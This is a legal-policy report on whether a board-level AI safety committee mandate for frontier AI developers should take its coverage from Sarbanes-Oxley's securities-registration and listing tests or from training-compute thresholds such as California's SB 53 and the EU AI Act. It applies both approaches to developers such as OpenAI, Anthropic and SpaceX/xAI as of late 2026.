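# Which Companies a Statutory Board Mandate Can Reach: Public Issuers and Frontier AI Developers

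## How Sarbanes-Oxley selects the companies it binds

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a US federal law on corporate governance and financial reporting. Congress passed it in July 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron exposed a large fraud on shareholders in which Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had taken part. The Act tightened the rules for auditors and created a new body to supervise them. It also required companies whose securities trade on a US exchange to have an audit committee, a board committee of independent directors who oversee the company's financial reporting and its outside auditor.

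That makes the Act an obvious precedent for a law on the boards of frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Such a law might require each developer to have a safety committee of independent directors that oversees the risks of its models. The law's drafters would have to decide early which firms it binds, through a rule called a coverage test. The coverage test in Sarbanes-Oxley is built from securities law. It depends on how a company has raised money and who holds its securities, not on what the company makes or how much harm its products could do to outsiders.

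### What the Act requires of boards

Section 301 of the Act added the board mandate to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 as section 10A(m). Every member of the audit committee must be an independent member of the company's board. A member may not take any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company apart from pay for board service, and may not be an affiliate of the company or its subsidiaries. The committee, not management, appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and resolves its disagreements with management over financial reporting.

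The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay them and the auditor the amounts the committee determines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, set out the detailed rules in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), which also require the company to pay the committee's ordinary administrative expenses. The SEC reasoned that a committee may not be effective if it depends on management's goodwill to cover its costs.

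### The definition of "issuer"

In ordinary securities law, an issuer is anyone who issues a security, including a start-up with three shareholders. Section 2(a)(7) of Sarbanes-Oxley defines the word more narrowly. Under that definition, printed in the U.S. Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility*, a company is an issuer if it has securities registered under section 12 of the Exchange Act or if section 15(d) of that Act requires it to file reports. A company is also an issuer while it has a registration statement pending under the Securities Act of 1933, which companies file before a public offering. A company preparing to go public therefore becomes an issuer when it files the statement, before the public owns any of its shares. If it withdraws the statement, it stops being an issuer unless another part of the definition applies.

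This report uses "private company" for a firm of any size with no registered securities and no duty to file SEC reports. The main ways a private company becomes an issuer are listing on an exchange, acquiring too many shareholders, and selling securities to the public.

**Listing on an exchange (section 12(b)).** The Exchange Act forbids brokers and dealers from trading a security on a national exchange unless the issuer has registered it for that exchange. Under section 12(b), the company applies to the exchange and files copies with the SEC, disclosing its business, finances, directors and large shareholders. The exchange then certifies that it has approved the security, and registration takes effect thirty days later, or sooner if the SEC allows. The section applies to bonds as well as shares.

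**Number of holders (section 12(g)).** A company that is not listed on an exchange must still register a class of shares if it has more than $10 million in total assets and the class has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors. Holders of record are, roughly, the people and entities named in the company's own list of shareholders. Accredited investors are, roughly, people and institutions that pass the SEC's tests of wealth, income or financial knowledge. The company counts its holders at the end of its fiscal year and then has 120 days to register. It can later end the registration by certifying that the class has fewer than 300 holders. Section 12(g) covers only equity, so bondholders do not count, and it exempts the securities of charities and similar nonprofits.

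**A past public offering (section 15(d)).** A company that sells securities under a Securities Act registration statement must report to the SEC, whether or not it lists them on an exchange. *Terminating Section 15(d) Reporting; Determining Voluntary Reporting Status* (Securities Law Blog, 2020) explains that a company can terminate a section 12 registration but can only suspend its section 15(d) duty. Suspension is automatic in any fiscal year that the company begins with fewer than 300 holders of record, except the year in which the registration statement took effect. The duty can revive if the number of holders rises again.

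According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, the statute itself grants this suspension. The company should send the SEC a notice, but the suspension does not depend on it. According to other staff guidance on PwC's site, a number of companies skip the notice and keep filing reports as if they were still required to. Section 2(a)(7) covers companies that are "required" to file under section 15(d). On that wording, a company that reports only by choice is not an issuer, even though an investor might see no difference in its filings.

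### Why the audit committee rule covers fewer companies than the Act

Not every issuer under section 2(a)(7) needs an independent audit committee, because Congress imposed the requirement through stock exchange listings rather than directly on companies. Section 301 orders the SEC to direct the exchanges to refuse a listing to any company that fails the requirements.

In its 2003 release, the SEC concluded that none of the detailed requirements apply to companies that file reports but have no listing. The requirements refer to the audit committee of "each issuer", which on its own could seem to cover every issuer, but the SEC read them together with the listing prohibition that introduces them. It also did not extend the requirements to companies whose shares traded only through the over-the-counter quotation services of the time, such as the Pink Sheets. Those services published dealers'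 prices but had no listing standards and no agreements with the companies, so the prohibition could not be enforced through them. A company could therefore have thousands of outside shareholders and file full annual reports without having any independent directors.

A hypothetical company with unlisted bonds shows the gap. Suppose four founders own all the shares of a firm and make up its whole board. The firm sells bonds to the public under a registration statement, 4,000 investors hold the bonds of record, and no exchange lists them. Section 15(d) requires the firm to report, which makes it an issuer, so much of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to it. Its auditor may not also keep its books or design its financial information systems, the lead audit partner must rotate off after five years, and the audit committee must approve the auditor's services in advance.

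But the Act defines "audit committee" as the entire board if a company has not set up a separate one, so the four founders are the audit committee and can approve the auditor's services themselves. Section 301's independence requirement does not apply to them.

If the firm then lists the same bonds on the New York Stock Exchange, the founders must bring independent directors onto the board to form a committee, even though the firm's business, owners and debts have not changed. Congress barred the listing of "any security" of a non-compliant company, and the SEC rejected requests to exempt debt, reasoning that bondholders also benefit from better oversight of financial reporting. If the bonds instead stay unlisted and the firm starts a later year with fewer than 300 holders, its reporting duty lapses for that year and it is no longer an issuer.

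Exchanges now enforce rule 10A-3, which appears as *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A listed company must promptly notify its exchange when an executive officer learns of a material breach, and the exchange must give the company a chance to cure it before any delisting. A newly public company can begin with one independent member on the committee, but it must make a majority of the committee independent within 90 days and the whole committee independent within a year. If a listed partnership or limited liability company has no board, the rule applies to the board of its general partner or managing member.

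The rule also covers foreign companies that list in the United States, with adjustments for practices such as Germany's seating of employees on supervisory boards. It does not cover American companies without a listing, and the penalty specific to the rule, loss of a listing, could not affect them.

### Why Congress used securities law

The choice fits the Act's stated purpose, which was to protect investors by "improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures" under the securities laws. A company that has no public investors and makes no such disclosures was not part of the problem Congress was addressing in 2002. Among companies that do have public investors, the public can most easily buy the securities of those listed on exchanges.

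Congress could also rely on the SEC, which already kept a register of the covered companies, reviewed their filings and could penalise them. Section 3 of Sarbanes-Oxley uses the SEC's existing enforcement powers by treating a violation of the Act as a violation of the Exchange Act, with the same penalties. Because the companies had already identified themselves by registering, Congress did not need to create an agency to find them or devise a way to measure them.

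Listing rules had also included audit committee requirements for decades. The SEC recounts that it first encouraged committees of independent directors in 1940 and that the exchanges adopted requirements in the 1970s, largely at its urging. In 1998 the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran the Nasdaq market, sponsored a committee on the subject. The committee issued ten recommendations in 1999, and both bodies revised their standards in response. By 2002 many listed companies had audit committees of some kind. Congress then set a federal minimum that the exchanges' rules had to meet, building on a practice the exchanges had developed under SEC supervision.

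This approach may carry over to AI only in part. Sarbanes-Oxley is meant to protect public investors, and it covers the companies that have them. A safety committee would protect users, bystanders and, on the more serious views of the risk, the public at large, most of whom are not investors in the developer. A developer can endanger them just as much whether it has ten shareholders or ten million. Securities registration would still offer an existing register and an experienced regulator, which are real advantages, but any overlap between registered developers and dangerous ones would be coincidental.

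### How a very large company stays below the holder limits

Section 12(g) of the Exchange Act forces companies to register whether they want to or not, but it has become a weak constraint on large private companies. Congress added it in 1964 and set the threshold at $1 million in assets and 750 holders, with the number of holders falling to 500 after two years. The SEC later raised the asset figure by rule. By 2012, according to an SEC staff report from October of that year, a company had to register once it had more than $10 million in assets and 500 holders of record of any kind.

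The Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act of 2012, or JOBS Act, kept the asset figure and raised the limit to 2,000 holders, or 500 holders who are not accredited. It also excluded from the count anyone who received shares under an employee compensation plan in a transaction exempt from Securities Act registration. For technology companies, this exclusion may matter more than the higher limit, because they pay much of their staff partly in shares.

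The table below shows the count for a hypothetical private company with $100 billion in assets. It assumes that the fifteen pooled vehicles, funds that each buy a block of shares for 200 investors, are themselves accredited.

| Who has a stake | People | Holders counted now | Of these, not accredited | Holders counted before the JOBS Act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accredited investors with shares in their own names | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
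| Other investors with shares in their own names | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Employees with shares from a compensation plan | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Investors in fifteen pooled vehicles | 3,000 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **10,700** | **1,715** | **300** | **7,715** |
| **Limit** | | **2,000** | **500** | **500** |

About 10,700 people have money in this company, but its count of holders is still 285 short of 2,000. Even if none of the fifteen vehicles were accredited, the count in the fourth column would rise only to 315. Under the old rule, the company would have passed the limit many times over, and its employees alone would have been enough to pass it. Only the first $10 million of the $100 billion matters under section 12(g), which measures how widely a company has spread its shares and is a poor guide to its size.

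A company under the shareholder limits can still end up exceeding them. The exclusion for employees covers only people who received their shares from the plan, so an outsider who buys shares from an employee counts. Companies can manage this by restricting transfers. Investors can also lose accredited status after they buy, and rule 12g-1, which FindLaw reprints, uses their status on the last day of the fiscal year. An investor who was accredited at purchase but no longer is on that day counts toward the lower limit, which applies to non-accredited holders.

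To prevent evasion, the SEC also counts the people behind a form of holding if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the form serves primarily to circumvent the registration requirement. Congress told the SEC in the JOBS Act to examine whether it needed new tools to enforce this rule, according to Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange Act Rule* (2012), and the staff's report made no recommendations. The word "primarily" leaves a lot of room, since a fund that pools small investors into a block large enough for the company to deal with has an ordinary commercial purpose, even though it also lowers the count.

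Market custom has also reduced the number of companies that section 12(g) covers, though nobody intended it to. Lofchie's comment on the *SEC Special JOBS Act Report on Issuer Registration under Section 12(g)* points out that the spread of book-entry holding left companies with fewer record holders, because their lists name the intermediary instead of the investor.

According to a Widener Law post on the staff report, the staff estimated that about 87 per cent of the companies then reporting because of section 12(g) would not have had to register under the new 2012 limit. The figure counts companies rather than assets and covers only the section 12(g) group, so it does not mean that the whole reporting system shrank by nearly that much. The staff also cited studies in favour of the contraction, according to the post. A developer with patient private backers can therefore grow almost without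 limit and never be forced to register, which would leave it outside a board mandate that depends on registration.

### The parts of the Act that reach private firms

Some provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley also bind private companies. Section 802 makes it a crime to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation. Section 1107 makes it a crime to retaliate against a person, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Neither crime depends on whether the offender works for an issuer, so an executive at an unlisted AI developer who shredded test results to obstruct a federal investigation could face prosecution under section 802.

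The Act's civil protection for whistleblowers, section 806, falls somewhere in between. It forbids companies with registered securities or a section 15(d) reporting duty, and their contractors and subcontractors, from punishing "an employee" for reporting certain kinds of fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whose employees the section protects. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which were public companies with no staff of their own. Lawson said she had suffered retaliation after questioning accounting methods that overstated the funds' expenses, and Zang said his employer had fired him for raising inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing. The firms replied that the section protects only the employees of public companies.

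Six of the nine justices sided with the employees. Contractors can rarely dismiss or demote another company's workers, so a ban on retaliation by contractors would do very little if it did not protect their own staff. Justice Ginsburg also cited the retaliation against Arthur Andersen employees who tried to report misconduct at Enron, and wrote that the firms' reading would have left the whole mutual fund industry outside the section. Justices Scalia and Thomas reached the same result from the text alone. The three dissenters feared that the ruling would extend to people with no connection to investor fraud, such as company officers' babysitters. The majority found little evidence of such cases and declined to set the section's outer limits, but noted the government's suggestion that the protection should cover only reports connected with the contractor's work for the public company.

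On this reading, a private AI developer that carries out a long contract for a listed company could owe its own staff protection under section 806. The section covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders. It would not protect an engineer who warned that a model was dangerous without alleging any of these.

So in 2002 Congress went beyond issuers when it prohibited particular acts, such as shredding a file or firing a witness. Anyone can commit such an act, so a legislature can forbid it without listing the companies covered. A duty to maintain a board committee is a continuing obligation, and the legislature has to identify in advance which companies owe it. Only some of the leading AI developers now have securities listed on a US exchange.

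## Attaching the duty to securities registration

Congress could require AI safety committees the way it required audit committees, by ordering the stock exchanges to refuse to list any frontier developer without one. In January 2026, such a rule would have covered Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. By December, it would also have covered Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI. OpenAI had prepared to list but was still private.

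### The case for using the existing system

A legislature that attaches the duty to securities registration needs few new institutions, because the SEC already keeps the register and reviews the filings. The legislature could reuse most of section 301 for the new committee, including the confidential channel for employees, who would use it to report concerns about models rather than accounting. Directors, lawyers and exchanges have more than twenty years' experience with this kind of committee.

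The threat of losing a listing may also deter an AI developer more than it would most companies. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, but had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large will probably want to sell more shares to the public eventually, so it would work hard to keep its listing. Delisting would also hurt shareholders, so an exchange might hesitate to do it, but the SEC could still use its ordinary enforcement powers.

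Supporters can also predict that the developers that need the most computing power will eventually have to list because private investors cannot supply enough money. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, came close to this view in an April 2026 interview that appears in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). She called the public markets "much bigger than the private markets" for a company that sees computing power as a competitive advantage. She also said that after a listing, outsiders check the balance sheet and "the SEC is governing you". If the prediction holds, a listing rule would reach each major developer at roughly the time it becomes large, without anyone having to design a new way to find them.

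### The listings of 2026

SpaceX went public first. It had taken over xAI in February, gaining the Grok models, xAI's data centres and the social network X, according to Income Magazine's *SpaceX a încheiat prima sa zi de tranzacţionare* (2026). SpaceX dates its registration statement to 20 May. The SEC declared it effective on 11 June, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports that the company received about $85.7 billion before costs.

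Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It announced the public filing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and trading on Nasdaq began the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the offering, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares.

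At the same time, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, without registering the shares under the Securities Act. More than a fifth of the combined $119.5 billion therefore came through a private sale, even though Anthropic was also conducting the largest public offering on record.

OpenAI announced its own confidential draft on 8 June. ABC News reported that the company had not decided when to list and warned that the wait might be long, because some of its plans, which it did not name, would probably be easier to carry out while it was private. The draft gave it the option of going public sooner if that proved better.

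The date has since moved back. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public". According to that article's headline, market conditions were not the cause. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported the delay amid growing public worry about AI safety. UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference on 4 November that the company would likely be ready in 2027. The most recent account, the Brazilian outlet Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), published on 1 December, cites the Financial Times and gives the first half of 2027 as the company's working date.

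### When each company became an issuer

A law could bind only listed companies or every issuer under Sarbanes-Oxley. The second group is larger, and a company joins it earlier, though how much earlier depends on what counts as filing.

The statutory definition of an issuer covers a company with a pending offering if it "files or has filed" a registration statement, according to OpenJurist's copy of the text. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis reads this to mean that a company becomes an issuer when it files, even if the SEC never declares the statement effective. On that reading, SpaceX became an issuer on 20 May, 23 days before its shares began trading, and Anthropic became one on 26 October, 24 days before its shares began trading.

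It is harder to say whether a confidential draft counts as a filing. If it does, Anthropic and OpenAI both became issuers by early June. The SEC had Anthropic's draft for at least 147 days before the company filed publicly, and by 1 December it had had OpenAI's for almost six months.

SEC staff do not treat a draft registration statement as a filing. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) explains that a company owes no registration fee when it submits a draft, because the statute charges the fee at filing. For the same reason, submitting a draft does not lift the ban on offering securities before filing. The company also need not sign the draft or include its auditor's consent. Staff took the same position in the SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), which covers emerging growth companies, the smaller firms for which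 Congress first created confidential review.

None of these answers mentions Sarbanes-Oxley, and they are only the views of staff, which the commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved. But the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of issuer refers to a registration statement "under the Securities Act", the Act the staff were interpreting, so "filed" probably means the same thing in both statutes. OpenAI's draft has therefore probably not made it an issuer. OpenAI could still be one if it had passed the shareholder limits in section 12(g), but nothing public suggests that it has.

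The staff's position leaves the timing largely to the developer. A company must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where managers market the shares to investors. Anthropic set its price range on 10 November, 15 days after it filed. A developer can therefore spend months preparing to list and come under an issuer-based law only in the last few weeks.

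Kirkland & Ellis advise that a company whose offering is on hold should generally withdraw its registration statement if it wants to avoid section 402 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which bans most loans to directors and executives. A company could avoid a safety committee requirement tied to registration in the same way.

Congress could close part of this gap by including companies that have submitted confidential drafts in the definition. That would have bound Anthropic and OpenAI from June. However, the public would not know that a company owed the duty unless it chose to announce its draft, as these two did. A grace period would instead delay the duty. If a safety committee rule copied the periods that newly public companies get for their audit committees, and counted from the day registration took effect, Anthropic's committee would need a majority of independent members by 16 February 2027 and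 only independent members by 18 November 2027.

OpenAI could become subject to a board mandate by registering bonds before it registers shares. The company plans to borrow in the debt market, according to Exame, and Kirkland & Ellis point out that registering a bond issue makes a company an issuer, just as registering shares does. A law covering issuers would apply once OpenAI filed to register the bonds, while one covering only listed companies would apply if it also listed them on an exchange. Neither would apply if OpenAI sold the bonds privately.

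### Ten developers under the listing test

The table applies both versions to ten developers as they stood on 1 December 2026. The last three are the American start-up Safe Superintelligence, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Developer | Shares on a US exchange | Issuer under Sarbanes-Oxley | Bound by a listing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes, since before 2026 | Yes |
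| Meta | Yes | Yes, since before 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, since before 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, since before 2026 | Yes |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Yes, from 12 June 2026 | Yes, from 20 May 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, from 19 November 2026 | Yes, from 26 October 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Probably not; confidential draft only | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | Apparently not | No |
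| Mistral | None known | Apparently not | No |
| DeepSeek | None known | Apparently not | No |

Six of the ten companies pass the test, up from four at the start of the year, and OpenAI would be the seventh if it lists in 2027. On 1 December the two versions of the law produced the same result for all ten. The choice between them matters during the few weeks before a listing and for companies that register bonds or shares without listing them.

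The test covers more of the industry than it would have a year earlier, which helps the case for it, but the companies it misses are still a serious problem. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and Alphabet, and it told the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. It is hard to justify a safety law that binds Anthropic's board but not OpenAI's.

### Financing and danger

Critics of the listing test say it sorts developers by how they raise money, which need not reflect how dangerous their models are. Altman made much the same point for a different purpose in June, when he was asked whether OpenAI was racing Anthropic to the stock market. He told CNBC that "going public is a financing event", as Mint reported.

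xAI is a good example. In January 2026 it was a private company, outside any listing rule. Five months later the rule would have covered it, because a rocket company had bought it and then sold shares. A listing test would have treated the Grok models as a matter for independent directors in June and as no concern of theirs in January, whatever the models could do on either date.

Defenders of the test can reply that money is a fair proxy for danger. Frontier models cost enormous sums to train, so the developers with the most capable models will usually have the greatest need for capital, which pushes them towards the exchanges. OpenAI's autumn fundraising gives this some support. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December, Exame reported, it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion,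 had given investors more time to join, and had still not closed the round. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests that part of the money had come in by early November. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, and a company losing money at that rate may not be able to put off a listing for long.

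But the full year's figures weaken the reply. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 without listing, slightly more than the $119.5 billion Anthropic raised from its public offering and private sale combined. Anthropic had also closed a $65 billion private round in May. Private investors can evidently fund a frontier developer for years, even if they are becoming choosier.

Pressure from employees who want to sell their shares has traditionally been one reason to list, but private companies have also found ways to ease it. In June OpenAI was planning a tender offer in which staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Outside buyers would count towards the section 12(g) limits, but a handful of large institutions could buy all the shares and add few holders to the total.

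Most developers that depend on outside investors will probably go public because they need capital, but that need doesn't determine when they will list or how large the models they have trained by then will be. It puts even less pressure on a developer with a rich parent company or a few patient backers. Requiring listed companies to have a safety committee would clearly give a developer already inclined to wait another reason to do so, though how often board rules have led companies to leave or avoid public markets is a separate empirical question.

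### Making large private companies register

Some advocates of securities-based coverage would reach the companies it misses by requiring more companies to register. They argue that a company can become a public institution because of its size and effect on people's lives, even if it never sells them a share. Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson, two scholars of securities law, are among those who write of a company's "publicness" in this sense. On this view, a firm with more than a billion users owes the public some openness and outside supervision of its managers. This would benefit investors, as well as workers, customers and governments that need to know how the firm is run. The argument supports a safety committee better than securities law's traditional purpose of protecting investors does.

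Turning the argument into a rule means rewriting section 12(g), and there are several ways to do it. One is to count the people who invest through pooled vehicles instead of the vehicles themselves. The hypothetical $100 billion company from the previous section had 1,715 holders of record, under the limit of 2,000. Counting the 3,000 people who invested through its fifteen pooled vehicles would raise the total to 4,700, and the company would have to register. Another way is to count employee shareholders. The company has 6,000 of them, so it would have to register even if each vehicle still counted as one holder.

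Both changes would still miss a developer with few owners, since a laboratory owned by its founder alone has one shareholder under any method of counting. To cover it, Congress would have to drop the holder count for very large companies and require registration based on size alone, measured by assets or by the price investors last paid. Prices from private rounds are imprecise. OpenAI's fell from a hoped-for $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion in about two months. But a threshold in the tens of billions of dollars would cover OpenAI at any of its reported valuations.

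Registration alone would not require a company to form a committee, because section 301 operates through exchange listing standards. Congress would have to require a safety committee at every issuer that trains frontier models and rely on the SEC to enforce the requirement, because exchanges cannot use delisting against unlisted companies.

Registration would also impose many requirements that have little to do with AI safety. OpenAI would have to publish quarterly reports and, for the first time, audited revenue and cost figures, even though the public cannot buy its shares on an exchange. Supporters of the publicness argument would welcome this disclosure, but a legislator who only wanted the committee might find registration an indirect way to get it. If the duty depends on size, a law can set a size threshold directly without changing the securities rules.

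In March 2025, the SEC's staff expanded the confidential review of draft registration statements, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements* (2025). The law firm describes the aim as helping companies raise capital by letting them consider an offering and keep their drafts private until they decide to go ahead. Easier preparation may lead more developers to list eventually. But it also gives developers longer to prepare without being issuers, and it does nothing to bring in companies that would rather stay private.

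### Listed conglomerates

Another objection is that the listing test reaches companies for reasons unrelated to AI. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build reusable rockets, and its most profitable business is the satellite internet service Starlink, according to Mint's *SpaceX makes Nasdaq debut at $150* (2026). It also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google for as much as $2.17 billion a month. Its directors supervise launches, satellites, a social network and data centres as well as the Grok models. A safety committee there might give AI little of its attention, or might turn to rocket safety instead, since that is also a pressing subject for the board.

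In 2002 Congress applied one audit committee rule to companies as different as banks, airlines and film studios. A conglomerate's audit committee has to follow every division whose figures reach the group accounts. A statute could likewise confine the safety committee to the group's AI models and require at least one member who understands them. SpaceX trains frontier models, so the statute should cover it, even though the share sale that triggers coverage also pays for rockets and satellites.

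Shareholder control is a harder problem than the breadth of the mandate. Musk holds roughly 85 per cent of the shareholder votes at SpaceX, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026), so he can choose the directors who would sit on the committee. Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, because its founders hold a bare majority of the votes through a special share. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some governance rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors, but it cannot exempt them from the audit committee rule, which federal law requires. If Congress left the safety committee to the exchanges' standards, the two developers that listed in 2026 might both be exempt. Drafters who want to bind them should write the duty into the statute, as section 301 does for audit committees.

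The complaint is strongest against a statute whose only test is whether a company is listed. Thousands of listed companies, such as restaurant chains, train no AI models and have no need for an AI safety committee. Any workable statute would need a second condition, such as having trained a model above a certain size. That condition would identify the developers, and the listing requirement would then only exempt the private ones. Based on the status of the ten developers in December 2026, it would exempt OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and DeepSeek. A legislature that can already reliably identify frontier developers would need a good reason to exempt those four, and the convenience of the SEC's register is a weak one when there are only about ten companies to track.

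## Covering developers by training compute

A law could bind every company that has trained a large enough model, whether or not its securities are registered. Legislatures that take this approach usually measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most American laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union sets it at 10^25, a tenth of that. OpenAI has almost certainly exceeded both thresholds, though a listing test would have missed it in December 2026.

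### The case for a compute test

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention, mainly because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its prediction error. Models with smaller errors tend to perform better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong aims. Each of these links is only a correlation, so Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

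Training compute still has practical advantages over better proxies. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for chips. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. This timing matters because a safety committee should be in place while management is still deciding what to train.

Training cost also rises roughly with compute, so a high threshold excludes nearly every company. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a low rental price. Most universities and start-ups spend far less than either amount on a training run.

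A law that covers developers by training compute applies regardless of their corporate form or source of finance, so neither SpaceX's purchase of xAI nor SpaceX's listing would have changed whether the law covered xAI's models.

Outsiders can check a developer's training compute, at least in principle. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that a regulator could calculate total operations from those bills without seeing the model or its data. This works best for developers that rent their chips. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX run their own data centres, so a regulator would have to inspect their records or trust their reports.

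### How to calculate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that the model processes. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

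Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with the same model.

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. A sparse model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, almost 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama, even if its total parameter count were many times larger. Even 10^25 operations would take 34 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore build a very large sparse model and stay far below the American threshold, but the formula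 is no reason to think such a model is safer.

A regulator that doesn't know the number of parameters or training tokens can start from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need just over a year to reach 10^26. Chips in real training runs work well below their rated speed, so the regulator would also need to know what fraction of that speed the developer achieved.

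There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter as long as the compute in leading models grows about fourfold a year, and they are probably right for most developers. But the details would matter a lot to a company close to the threshold, especially if crossing it meant putting new directors on the board.

### What each law counts

The largest disagreement is over whether to count compute used after the main training run, called pre-training. Developers follow pre-training with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They reason that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that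 recounting each time would be a burden.

California took the broader approach in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. Counting pre-training alone would leave it out. Heim and Koessler's 2024 case for ignoring reinforcement learning compute weakens as developers use more of it.

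SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power to do so. A small firm that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's very large model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer.

The same wording may not cover some corporate groups. If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, neither has used 10^26 operations itself. A court might treat the two as one developer, but a board mandate would be safer if it added affiliates' compute together.

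The EU's AI Act counts even more compute than SB 53 does, since one of its recitals includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model). Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

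Representative Obernolte's bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations and uses a counting rule close to that of California's SB 53. SB 53 also uses revenue to single out the largest developers, and the bill uses revenue and spending. An official in the Commerce Department would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The bill requires that official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because such advances are the main reason to lower a threshold.

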